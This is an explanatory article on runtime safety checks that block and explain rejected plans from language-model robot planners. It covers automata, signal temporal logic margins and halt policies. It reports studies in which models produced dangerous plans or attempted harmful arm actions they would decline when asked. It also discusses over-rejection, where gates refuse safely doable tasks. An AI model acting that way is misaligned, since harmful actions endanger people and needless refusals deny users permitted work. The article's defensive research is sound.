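# Runtime safety checks that tell a robot's planner why its plan was rejected

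## What are these checks, and why do they return a reason?

A runtime safety check is software that compares what a robot is about to do with a list of safety rules and blocks any action that breaks them. It sits between the robot and the program that plans the robot's actions, which is now often a large language model. Some checks only block actions, while others also report to the planning program which rule was broken and how, so that it can look for another way to do the same job under the same rules.

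### The parts and the loop

The *planner* proposes what the robot should do. It may be a language model or a classical search program, which searches possible sequences of actions for one that reaches the goal. The *state* describes the world at a given moment, such as where the robot is, which doors are open, and what the gripper holds. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should turn the current state into the desired one.

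*SLoSa* (2026), a project that trains small language models to plan for robots, uses the standard definitions. A plan is a finite list of actions $[a_1, \ldots, a_T]$, each with preconditions and effects. The plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold in the state left by the previous action, or $s_{i-1} \models \operatorname{Pre}(a_i)$ for each step $i$. An executable plan can still hurt someone, and even a safe one may not reach the goal.

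A *constraint* is a rule that every execution must obey, whatever the goal, and the *constraint set* is all the constraints in force during a task. The *runtime check* is a component outside the planner that tests plans or single actions against the constraint set, either before the robot moves or while it is moving. A plan is *admissible* if the check finds it consistent with every constraint, and *inadmissible* otherwise. An admissible plan may still violate a constraint, because the check works from a state description that may be wrong.

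The planner proposes a plan and the check tests it. If the plan is admissible, it goes to the robot. Otherwise, the check blocks it and sends the planner a refusal. A *bare rejection* contains only the refusal, while an *explained rejection* adds a *violation report*, which lists the constraint the plan broke, the step that broke it and the facts that made it a violation. The planner then produces a new plan (*replanning*), which goes through the same check.

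Versions of the loop differ in what they send back and in whether the rules can change. *Soteria* (2026) applies the loop to language-model agents that call software tools rather than move robots. In one worked example, the model tries to skip a required step in a cancellation. The system blocks the call and returns an error listing the available actions, and the model corrects itself. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), the inspecting component returns a corrected plan, which must also pass inspection, and a revised set of constraints. It can add rules that an earlier selection missed and drop rules that do not apply, whereas in the basic loop only the plan can change.

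### A robot on its way to the bathroom

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of the loop. A household robot in the kitchen must reach the bathroom. Two constraints require it to enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. If the robot can walk directly between any two rooms, only these constraints determine its route, so it has to visit the bedroom, the living room and the bathroom, in that order.

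The rooms contain no hazards and the rules are artificial, but the rules have the same form as ones that do matter, such as cutting the power before opening an electrical panel. A step is wrong only when something else that must come first has not happened yet.

In the run that Yang and colleagues print, the language model first proposes walking to the bathroom. The check blocks this step, and the model receives an error message that it would violate the constraint "you have to enter living room before bathroom". The model then proposes the living room. The check blocks that too, with a message citing the rule that the robot must enter the bedroom first and noting that it is still in the kitchen and has not done so. On the third attempt, the model puts the bedroom first, and the rest of the plan passes the check. The model needed two error messages because the first mentioned only the living-room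 rule.

### Why the check sits outside the planner

A simpler design would only write the rules into the language model's prompt. Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and it kept to the rules in only 54 to 62% of simulated household runs, depending on the set of tasks and on whether experts had reworded the rules. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. But at least one recent design still avoids relying on the model to keep the robot's steps in order. In *ViTL*, by Liang, Dai and Vasile (2026), a language model translates the user's command into a logical formula once, and a separate program built from that formula picks each place the robot goes next. They argue that reasoning errors are less likely to accumulate this way than if the model were asked again at every step.

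The problem probably gets worse as the number of rules grows. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested how well models judge whether temporal constraints (rules about order and time) are satisfied, and accuracy fell as constraints were added. On simple formulas the drop mostly affected smaller models, but on complex ones it affected frontier models too. No way of wording the constraints reliably helped. Judging a sequence is a different task from planning one, but a planner that cannot tell whether a rule is satisfied is poorly equipped to enforce it on its own plans.

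Skill at planning does not prevent dangerous plans either. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models tasks whose descriptions implied a danger without stating it, such as having to put down a knife when a child is near the table. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on 0.4% of tasks but produced dangerous plans on more than 28%. Among the 18 open-source models, planning success ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size, while the share of plans that avoided the danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Nobody had told these models the rules, so the results are evidence of what they notice unprompted, and none of the models is newer than 2025. The results are a good reason to write the rules down, but they don't show whether putting them in the prompt is enough.

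Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harm in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then gave the same model the camera frames from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, but none of 15 harmless controls. The experiment covers one model and three tasks, and Grover asked the question about recorded frames, not in a live loop. No version of the prompt for controlling the arm included a safety reminder, so the experiment is not evidence about the effect of stated rules. It does support making the safety question a separate step, even when the same model answers it.

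A separate checking step could still let the planner make the final decision, but a component outside the planner can overrule it. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), any violation during execution halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action. The outside component can also be much simpler than the planner. To test the bathroom plan, a program only needs to track which rooms the robot has entered.

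### Why a bare rejection may not be enough

If the check blocks the walk to the bathroom and returns a refusal without a reason, the robot is just as safe as it would be with an explanation. But without the reason, it is harder for the planner to choose what to do next.

A language model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the text it is given. Yang and colleagues write the distribution for a replacement action $t'_i$ as $P(t'_i \mid l_{agent}, T_{i-1})$, where $l_{agent}$ is the information in the prompt and $T_{i-1}$ is the sequence of steps so far. Blocking an action changes neither of these, so the model keeps drawing from the same distribution and is likely to propose something close to the blocked action. What Yang and colleagues call *reprompting* adds an explanation $l_A$ to the prompt. This changes the distribution to $P(t'_i \mid l_{agent}, T_{i-1},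 l_A)$, which favours admissible actions if the explanation is good.

Yang and colleagues did not test this argument, since they did not run a version that blocked actions without explaining them. It is also slightly overstated, because a refusal added to the prompt still shows the model that this action failed here. That might be enough in the bathroom example, where the bedroom is the only room left to try once the bathroom and the living room have been refused. Elimination works when there are few options. But some of the simulated tasks listed 105 objects on average, most of them open to more than one action, and a planner that rules out one possibility at a time could take a long time. Or it might treat the bathroom as off limits and give up. That would be *over-rejection*, which means refusing or abandoning a task that the robot could have done safely.

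A plain "no" also hides the type of failure. The verifier in *SLoSa* distinguishes plans that break an action's preconditions from plans that run but violate a safety constraint, and has a separate verdict for safe plans that miss the goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot systems, notes that the remedy depends on the fault. A plan that breaks a rule needs repair, one that exceeds the robot's physical abilities needs to be replaced with a feasible one, and one that is based on incomplete information requires the robot to look again or ask someone. After a bare rejection, the planner cannot tell whether the bathroom is temporarily off limits, the door is locked, or the robot's position is uncertain.

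Language-model agents in general are not usually told why an action was rejected. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for these agents, reports that all but one of the enforcement systems it covers respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it and carrying on, or aborting the task. The exception replaces the offending tool call with a compliant one; a check that does this with a robot's actions is called a *shield*. None of the systems constructs a new section of the plan that satisfies every constraint and still leads to the goal. The planner has to do that, and a violation report gives it information it can use.

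### Where the idea came from

The practice of putting a small, trusted check between a program and the things it could damage comes from computer security. In the early 1970s, researchers concerned with military computers described the *reference monitor*, a component that checked every request for protected data and returned only yes or no. It had to be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small enough for people to verify.

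Runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop, added rules about sequences of events. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, were among its early contributors. The field's method turns a formal rule into a monitor, which checks whether the events of a running program follow the rule. A common example, which has the same form as the bathroom rule, requires a Java program to check whether a list has another item before taking the next one.

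The explanations have another source, a system that Raman, Lignos and colleagues described in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013). It took a person's instructions in ordinary English and either produced a controller guaranteed to carry them out or explained why it could not. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes the extended version. If a user tells the robot not to go to the kitchen, to visit the kitchen, and always to keep its camera on, the system reports only the conflict over the kitchen. It looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that no controller can satisfy together but that would become achievable if the user dropped any one of them. In a hospital example, the robot must carry meals to all the patients' rooms without entering a public room, and the system traces the failure to a central hall that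 counts as public. The system gave these explanations to the user, who could then change the instructions.

Yang and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2023 in what they called a "safety chip". A person writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for rules about order and time, and an expert checks the translation. Software turns the formulas into an automaton, which tracks what the rules still permit and checks whether the next action is allowed. If it isn't, a language model receives the constraints, the blocked action and the change of state it would have caused, and writes an explanation that is added to the planner's prompt. Yang and colleagues thought language models too unreliable to detect violations, so they used them only to explain the ones the automaton found. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*,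 a January 2026 survey of the security of such robots, counts formal rules enforced during execution among the most rigorous defences available and includes explanations that trigger replanning as part of the method.

Between 2013 and 2023, the recipient of the explanation changed from a person who could withdraw an instruction to a planner that could only change its plan. Yang and colleagues treat preventing harm, finishing the task and keeping people informed as separate functions. The chip prevents harm by stopping the robot before it enters an unsafe state, which works with any planner and requires no explanation. Reprompting helps language-model planners finish the task. Systems that already work in temporal logic can also give the user detailed feedback about which constraints a command violates.

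A system can do well at one of these and badly at another. If a check refused everything, it would prevent every harm its rules cover, but the robot would finish nothing, so Yang and colleagues score safety and task success separately. A report that works for a planner may mean little to a nurse, and even a clear message to the nurse will not stop a moving arm. Sometimes the robot should fail. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the constraints contradicted the task itself. The planners that had the rules only as instructions carried on and broke them, while the one with the safety chip aborted without entering an unsafe state. Replanning could not have solved the problem. Someone had to drop the task or change a rule, and to do that they would have needed to know which rule blocked the task.

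## How does the check decide that a plan is inadmissible?

The bathroom rules are easy to check because they depend only on which rooms the robot has entered. Other rules depend on how close the robot comes to a person, or on whether the pot it is about to heat is metal, which a list of rooms doesn't show. Four kinds of test cover these cases: preconditions of single actions, automata built from temporal logic, numerical margins on the robot's path, and logical inference over facts about objects. One system may use several.

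### Preconditions

The simplest test simulates the plan, applying each action's effects in turn and stopping if the next action's preconditions don't hold. When Yang and colleagues tried their safety chip on a real robot, they added a precondition checker that ruled out "pick up mail" whenever the robot was not near the mail.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with an existing program called VAL. VAL validates plans written in PDDL, a standard language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. If a plan fails, the language model that proposed it receives the failing action and the precondition that did not hold. An invalid plan scores higher if a larger share of its actions would run before the failure, which gives a rough measure of progress.

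Most preconditions describe what the robot is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. A designer can still include a safety rule among them, for example by making "power off" a precondition of "open electrical panel". The bathroom rules are harder to express as preconditions because preconditions refer to the current state. The robot's current location doesn't indicate whether it has been to the bedroom, so the designer would have to add a fact such as "has visited the bedroom" to the state, and a similar fact for every other rule about the past.

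### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic saves the designer this bookkeeping. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the bathroom". A run of the robot then becomes a sequence $\sigma = \sigma_0\sigma_1\sigma_2\ldots$, in which each entry lists the propositions that are true at that moment. Apart from the usual "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\rightarrow$), the rules here need five operators:

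- $X\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next moment.
- $F\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $G\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (strong until): $\psi$ holds now or at some later moment, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that.
- $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ (weak until): either $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds, or $\psi$ never happens and $\varphi$ holds forever.

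Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) define strong until in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The formula $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds at position $i$ of the sequence if $\psi$ holds at some $j \geq i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every $k$ with $i \leq k < j$. Weak until is then $(\varphi\,U\,\psi) \vee G\varphi$.

The two bathroom rules become

$$(\neg\,\text{bathroom})\;W\;\text{living room} \quad\wedge\quad (\neg\,\text{living room})\;W\;\text{bedroom}.$$

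The robot must stay out of the bathroom until it has entered the living room, and out of the living room until it has entered the bedroom. If the formula used strong until ($U$) instead of $W$, it would also require the robot to visit the living room and the bedroom. A robot sent to wipe the kitchen table would then have to enter both rooms before it could finish. Strong until is therefore a poor choice for most prohibitions, but it can suit a task the robot must carry out. Tumova and colleagues give a formula of the same shape, with $U$, for making a robot do things in sequence.

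$U$ and $W$ are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues use $W$ for "before" rules in the appendix to their paper, but an example in the main text translates "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" with $U$. In that example, the robot must not pick up a pie until the salmon is in the freezer. Read literally, the formula requires the robot to put the salmon in the freezer even if it never needs to pick up the pie.

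Software builds an automaton with four states from the bathroom formula, and the automaton moves between them as the robot enters rooms. Entering the kitchen never changes the state, so the table omits the kitchen.

| Current state | Robot enters bedroom | Robot enters living room | Robot enters bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | Bedroom visited | Violation | Violation |
| Bedroom visited | Bedroom visited | Both visited | Violation |
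| Both visited | Both visited | Both visited | Both visited |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The robot starts in the kitchen, with the automaton in the state "nothing visited". The planner proposes "walk to bathroom". The check works out that this action would change "the robot is in the bathroom" from false to true, and looks up the result of that change in the top row. The result is "violation", so the check blocks the action. Since the robot has not moved, the automaton stays in "nothing visited". The check blocks "walk to living room" for the same reason. "Walk to bedroom" leads to "bedroom visited", and "walk to living room" then leads to "both visited". From there no move can break either rule, so the robot can now enter the bathroom.

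One action can change several propositions along the way. In another run reported by Yang and colleagues, the robot walks from a bookshelf to a bedside table and passes a lamp and a hallway, each of which has a rule attached. The safety chip also tracks the propositions between actions, because a check that compared only the start and end of the walk would have missed both the lamp and the hallway.

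Some checks use LTL without building an automaton. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model translates the task into LTL, and a language model then judges each action alongside a handful of neighbouring ones, using the propositions from the formula. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is $F(\text{heat water}) \wedge F(\text{add tea}) \wedge F(\text{serve})$. This formula requires all three actions, in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. The language model judging the plan has to use commonsense knowledge to detect that the order is wrong.

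That common sense can be useful. In a longer tea-making plan, the system adds a missing tea bag and removes a second pouring of the tea, and nobody had to write rules about either. But a check that relies on common sense is weaker, because the same plan might get a different verdict on another day. An earlier action that matters may also fall outside the group of actions given to the model, whereas the automaton's state carries the relevant history however long ago it happened.

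### Rules that the robot can break only by stopping

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a check has only the part of the run that has happened so far, called a *prefix*. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that a monitor should treat this prefix as the beginning of a longer run rather than a complete one. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines a *bad prefix* as one whose every continuation violates the formula, and a *good prefix* as one whose every continuation satisfies it. The verdict on any other prefix is inconclusive. Going straight from the kitchen to the bathroom is a bad prefix, which is why the monitor can't leave the violation state once it gets there.

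Prohibitions such as "never put the book in the mailbox" have bad prefixes, but obligations may have none. Yang and colleagues' household tests included the rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", or $G(\text{open} \rightarrow F\,\neg\text{open})$. While the fridge is open, the robot hasn't broken the rule, because it could still close it. Once the fridge is closed, the rule still isn't permanently satisfied, because the robot could open it again. The verdict therefore stays inconclusive as long as the robot keeps acting. A check that blocked every inconclusive action would never let the robot open the fridge.

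The safety chip applies a stricter test when the planner proposes to stop. Some of the automaton's states are *accepting*, meaning that the robot has no requirements left to meet. During the run, the chip allows an action if the resulting state still has a path to an accepting state. It allows the robot to stop only if the robot is already in an accepting state.

In the run with the bookshelf, the planner puts the book on the shelf and declares the task done. The chip blocks the stop because, after putting the book there, the robot must also visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The planner adds both and tries to stop again, but the chip blocks it because the robot had walked through the hallway and must therefore visit the statue later. None of the actions was wrong, and the planner could resolve both refusals by adding more actions.

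The difference between weak and strong until also appears only at the end of a plan. Both versions of the bathroom rules have the same table, so the same moves lead to "violation". With $W$, the robot may stop in any of the other three states. With $U$, it may stop only in "both visited", because before that it still has a required visit to make. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) likewise notes that, for $p\,U\,q$ in general, a run in which only $p$ has happened so far is neither a good prefix nor a bad one.

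A robot that never tries to finish never faces the stricter test, so it can leave the fridge open all afternoon. Adding a deadline to the rule fixes this. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stove that the robot must turn off within ten minutes. If the stove is still on after ten minutes, the robot has broken the rule, and the check doesn't have to wait for the robot to finish. Plain LTL doesn't measure elapsed time, so such rules need an extension that adds time bounds.

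### Margins on a trajectory

An automaton returns the same verdict whether a robot misses a person by a centimetre or by two metres. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) keeps the temporal operators but applies them to measured quantities, such as distance or speed, over intervals of real time. It also assigns each formula a number, its *robustness* $\rho$, whose size is the margin by which the trajectory satisfies the formula (positive $\rho$) or violates it (negative $\rho$).

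For a simple requirement such as "the distance $d$ is at least $c$", the robustness is $d - c$. In a compound requirement, "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over the time in question, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1.25 m from people, and its sensors measure 2.0, 1.6 and 1.1 m as it drives past someone. Then

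$$\rho = \min(2.0 - 1.25,\; 1.6 - 1.25,\; 1.1 - 1.25) = \min(0.75,\; 0.35,\; -0.15) = -0.15.$$

The robot broke the rule, and at the worst moment it was 15 cm too close. The two safe readings don't make up for the bad one, as is right for a safety rule, whereas they would in an average. The result covers only the moments of measurement, so it would not show if the robot came even closer between readings.

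Somebody has to choose the 1.25 m or obtain it from data. Nukapotula and colleagues learned their limits from recordings of people steering a robot along pavements. Their formula has 17 parts, all of which must hold at all times. One part requires a clearance of at least 0.48 m, and another raises this minimum to 0.6 m when fewer than three people are around.

If the robot passes a single person at 0.55 m, the part about 0.48 m has a robustness of $0.55 - 0.48 = 0.07$. The other part contains an "or", so its robustness is the larger of $1 - 3 = -2$ for the number of people and $0.55 - 0.6 = -0.05$ for the distance. The two parts are joined by "and", so the overall robustness is the smaller of $0.07$ and $-0.05$, and the plan fails by 5 cm. The sign is reliable here, but the size needs care because the calculation compared a number of people with a number of metres. Unless the designer rescales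 the quantities, a larger margin doesn't always mean a safer path.

### Facts about objects

None of these tests would stop a robot from microwaving a metal pot unless someone had thought to forbid it. A list of every dangerous pair of object and appliance would be long and would always have gaps. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead write general rules and have a program work out how they apply.

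The check uses two stores of knowledge. One is an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, which also contains the safety rules. The other describes the objects in the scene, including their material, state and location. For each step of the plan, a reasoning program checks whether the two together imply a hazard. For example, if the scene description lists a pot as metal and the plan switches on the microwave with the pot inside, a rule about metal in a running microwave yields a spark hazard. The same rule applies to any metal object, such as a fork.

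Wu and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from safety documents and cite the sentences it relied on. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days. The check applies the rules without the language model, so the same scene and plan always get the same verdict. But it will still pass a pot that is misidentified as plastic from the camera images.

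### Looking ahead

A check that reacts only to violations that have already happened can approve an action that makes one unavoidable. Suppose a robot leaves its charger, the only one in the building, with 40% charge and must not run flat before it gets back. The return journey costs as much as the journey out. After spending $x$% on the way out, the robot has $40 - x$ left and needs $x$ to return, so it can get back only if

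$$40 - x \geq x, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \leq 20.$$

The last admissible point on the way out is therefore where the robot has spent 20% of the battery and has 20% left. A check that only tested whether the battery was empty would let the robot go twice that far, and by the time it detected a violation, the robot would have been unable to get back for half the journey. The limit also depends on how much charge the return trip is predicted to use. If the way back is uphill and uses one and a half times as much charge as the way out, the robot must turn round after spending 16%.

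The safety chip looks ahead through the logic of the rules and blocks any action that would leave no path to an accepting state. For example, suppose a robot has two rules similar to those Yang and colleagues use: it must never enter the kitchen after picking up the bleach, and it must eventually go to the kitchen after picking up a dirty cup. The robot picks up a dirty cup in the living room, and the planner then proposes picking up the bleach. This breaks neither rule yet, but the chip blocks it because no continuation could satisfy both.

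It can do this because it joins all the rules into one automaton. If each rule had its own automaton, both would allow the bleach, since each rule could still be satisfied on its own. But when the joined automaton reaches the violation state, that doesn't identify the rule responsible, so the system has to work that out separately. An automaton built only from the rules also has no map or battery model, so it would treat a path through the kitchen as open even if the kitchen door were locked.

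Checks on motion usually simulate the movement ahead. When Nukapotula and colleagues use their learned formula to check a driving or navigation program, they predict five steps of movement for each action the program could take. They reject the program's choice if its predicted path violates the formula and a person or vehicle is close by. Five steps may be enough to avoid walking into someone, but they are too few for the robot with the low battery, which runs out of power long after the action that made this unavoidable.

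### Before the robot moves, or while it moves

A check can test the whole plan in advance or test each action as its turn comes. Testing in advance catches a violation in the last step before the robot starts, while the plan can still be changed freely. It also helps with obligations, because the check can see whether any remain unmet at the end of the plan. In the bookshelf run, the planner produced its actions one at a time. A check on a complete plan would have found the missing trip to the television before the robot picked up the book. It might not have found the missing trip to the statue, because that obligation came from the hallway, which appears nowhere in the plan and depends on the robot's route.

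Zhan and colleagues show the same limit with an oven. A list of actions is enough to confirm that the robot will turn the oven off if it has turned it on, as one rule requires. Another rule requires kitchen paper to stay away from the oven while it is on, and the list isn't enough to check this because it doesn't specify where everything will be. They therefore run the plan in a simulator, combine the resulting trajectories into a tree and test every branch. In their example, every branch breaks some rule. One leaves kitchen paper near the oven, and another breaks a rule about holding a knife.

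Even a good simulation leaves out a person who walks in partway through. A live check measures what is actually happening, but its measurements may arrive late. Nukapotula and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in an office with a simple distance monitor and a minimum clearance of 1.00 m. At its closest, the robot came within 0.975 m of someone, a robustness of −0.025. The monitor could respond only once the robot was already inside the limit. The robot touched nobody, because a metre leaves room to react. Designers who rely on live checks need to set limits with similar slack.

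Many systems therefore check plans both before and during execution. In EvoPlan, VAL first tests the whole plan. The navigation software then turns each action into a series of points on the map, and the system tests these against the learned formula before the robot sets off. During the drive, a monitor keeps testing the measured path. Wu and colleagues check only beforehand. Logical inference is slow, so they test all the steps in parallel, and checking the whole plan takes about as long as checking its most complicated step. They intend this for careful planning, not quick reactions.

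### When the check cannot tell

Sometimes the check lacks a fact it needs. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines the verdict as "true" if the rule holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" if it fails in every such run, and "unknown" otherwise.

Suppose the bathroom robot loses track of its position for a minute and then finds itself back in the kitchen. It may or may not have entered the bedroom in the meantime, but it has certainly not been in the living room. The automaton could be in "nothing visited" or in "bedroom visited", and the check can carry both possibilities forward:

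- "Walk to bathroom" leads to "violation" from either state, so the check can reject it without knowing which is right.
- "Walk to living room" leads to "violation" from one state and "both visited" from the other, so the verdict is "unknown".
- "Walk to bedroom" leads to "bedroom visited" from either state. It is safe, and it also removes the uncertainty.

Many checks treat whatever they have no record of as false. PDDL planners normally make this *closed-world assumption*. If nobody has recorded what a pot is made of, the check treats it as non-metal and allows it in the microwave. Ordinary LTL monitors can make the same mistake. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives the monitor separate propositions for "known to be true" and "known to be false". On one run where a standard monitor returned "true", the extended version returned "unknown".

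Wu and colleagues make the *open-world assumption*, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If the verdict depends on the pot's material and the scene description doesn't include it, the verdict is "unknown" and the system asks the user a question. They tested this by adding errors to the scene description, such as a liquid of unknown type or an object listed as both plastic and metal. In every case the system asked a question instead of going ahead with a hazardous plan.

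Numerical margins also have an "unknown" zone. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the reading of 1.1 m means the true distance is between 0.9 and 1.3 m, so the robot may or may not have kept the required 1.25 m. The check can decide only if the robustness is above 0.2 or below −0.2.

The check should handle this "unknown" differently from the inconclusive verdict on the open fridge. The fridge rule is undecided because the robot has not finished, so the check should let it continue and check again when it tries to stop. The pot's material is already fixed, even though the check doesn't know what it is, and if it is metal, continuing starts the fire. A check that reports both cases with the same symbol, as three-valued monitors commonly do, needs another way to tell them apart before it lets the robot move.

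## What does the robot do when a check fails?

In the bathroom example, blocking a step does no harm because the robot is standing in the kitchen and can stay there. A robot that is already driving, or pouring from a kettle, can't simply do nothing. Designers have six main responses, which differ in how much they leave the planner to do.

| Response | What the robot does | What the planner can still do |
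|---|---|---|
| Final halt | Stops, and the check refuses every later action | Nothing in this run |
| Temporary hold | Waits in place | Try again once the data, the scene or the plan has changed |
| Blocking one action | Skips that action | Choose another action towards the same goal |
| Substituting an action | Carries out an admissible action instead | Carry on from wherever the substitute leaves the robot |
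| Rewriting the plan | Follows a corrected plan | Very little, unless the world changes again |
| Asking a person | Waits for an answer | Plan with whatever the person has added |

### A halt that ends the run

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes SafeGate, the system with the strictest response to a failed check. SafeGate gives each task a *task safety contract* with three kinds of condition. A *guard* must hold before a given type of action, an *invariant* must hold in every state, and an *abort condition* describes a danger that must never arise. One of the paper's example commands is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. Its contract might include a guard that the lid is on before the robot lifts the cup, an invariant that the cup stays upright, and an abort condition that a child is holding on to the robot.

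Before the robot moves, SafeGate predicts the states $s_0, \ldots, s_L$ that the plan $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ would produce. If the contract consists of invariants $I$, guards $G$ and abort conditions $A$, the plan passes when, at every step $i$:

- $s_i \models \varphi$ for every invariant $\varphi \in I$;
- $s_{i-1} \models g$ for every guard $g \in G$ that applies to the action $a_i$;
- $s_i \not\models \alpha$ for every abort condition $\alpha \in A$.

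An abort condition is logically the negation of an invariant, but the monitor tests the two at different times. It tests guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions both before and after. The monitor can therefore use an abort condition to detect a danger that arose between two actions.

If a plan fails before the robot has moved, SafeGate records the step, the action and the condition that failed, and allows a limited number of repairs before it rejects the command. During execution, any violation triggers an *absorbing* halt, which the monitor never leaves. The monitor still writes a violation record, but the planner can't use it in that run because the monitor would block the first action of any new plan. To move again, the robot needs a new monitor with a new contract, which SafeGate compiles only for a command it has authorised.

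There is good reason to halt rather than retry immediately. The plan had already passed a check on the predicted states, so a violation during execution means part of the prediction was wrong, and an immediate retry might rely on the same error. Halting also prevents the planner from trying variations until the monitor misses a violation.

But the same response suits some violations better than others. The monitor detects a failed guard before the action happens, so it could block that action and let the rest of the task continue. It detects a failed invariant only once the robot is in a state that breaks the rule. If the robot has come too close to a child, an absorbing halt keeps it there by blocking the action that would move it away. The SafeGate paper describes its tests on a physical robot only in words, as showing that the invariants were useful, so the tests don't settle how much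 this matters.

### Blocking one action

A check can also refuse a single action and leave the planner in charge of the task. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for large models that control a robot arm directly, using three gates. At each gate, a fast model uses the camera images to score the proposal's safety from 0 to 1, and the gate refuses the proposal if the score is too low. The *task gate* reviews the user's instruction, and only this gate can end the task. The *action gate* reviews each proposed movement. The *commit gate* pauses a longer movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

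In one simulated task, the robot has to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop is in the way. The action gate rejects a route over the laptop, and the planner then finds one around it. The planner receives only the rejection, without the score or a reason. However, it shares 13 written safety rules with the gates, and one forbids carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, so the planner has a fair chance of working out what was wrong. Its instructions also tell it to look at the scene again and not to resubmit the same action.

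Zhu and colleagues chose blocking because they don't fully trust the fast models. If a gate blocks a safe action by mistake, the planner can propose another, whereas a halt would end the task. Blocking doesn't help when a gate passes an unsafe action, because the action goes ahead. It is therefore odd that the commit gate, which reviews the operations that are hardest to undo, accepts any score above 0.3 while the other two gates require more than 0.5.

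With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero over 276 simulated runs, and the share of safe successes rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. Harmful runs include near misses, such as carrying milk over a power strip. In the 63 runs where the robot had to find a safer way to do an acceptable task, harmful runs fell from 20 to zero. Most were replaced by safe but unfinished runs, which rose from 7 to 25, while safe completions rose only from 36 to 38.

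A better judge seems to help with this. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the fast model with GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, the planner safely completed 55 of the 63 runs, again without harm. But each review took about 12 seconds instead of about two. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of blocking, because the planners in the comparison runs had neither the gates nor the written rules.

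Blocking depends heavily on the planner, so it works less well with a poor one. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the system cut harmful runs from 61.2% to 12.7%. Luna kept proposing unsafe actions, and some passed the gates.

### Matching the response to the violation

A check can also choose its response according to what went wrong. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, built such a check for two robots in a shared space, a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. For each proposed movement, the check computes a *reachable tube*, which contains every position the robot could occupy during the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for a bounded amount of disturbance. It then tests three conditions:

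1. The tube does not touch any obstacle, after the check has enlarged each obstacle by a safety margin.
2. The tube stays inside the corridor that the system has identified as passable.
3. The tubes of the two robots do not overlap.

If the tube leaves the corridor without touching anything, the robot holds its position while the system looks for another path. If the tube touches an obstacle, the robot stops. For overlapping robots, the paper's decision formula specifies a stop, but its algorithm and summary table specify a hold. The inconsistency matters because the paper defines "stop" as final and "hold" as a pause while the system reassesses the scene.

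The robot usually holds as well when the scene description is malformed or a command is too old to use. Neither problem shows that the plan is unsafe, so the robot may only need fresh data. A final halt would abandon the task even if the only problem was a slow network.

One test shows why it helps to separate the conditions. The four-legged robot spent 12 seconds in front of a descending staircase. There was nothing to bump into, so the obstacle condition held in all 361 decision cycles, but the corridor condition failed every time and the gate withheld every movement. Staying in place and looking for another path is sensible here, since no collision is imminent and another direction may be safe.

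Across all four test scenes, totalling 65 seconds, the gate withheld motion in 60.2% of decision cycles. It did so in 43.6% of cycles even in an office with no moving obstacles. These figures don't show how often the gate was right to refuse. The results also label the refusals only as "wait" or "caution", so they don't show how often a violation led to a stop, a hold or a new path.

### When stopping is not safe

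Halting, holding and waiting for a person all assume that the robot is safe when it stands still. Three things can make this false.

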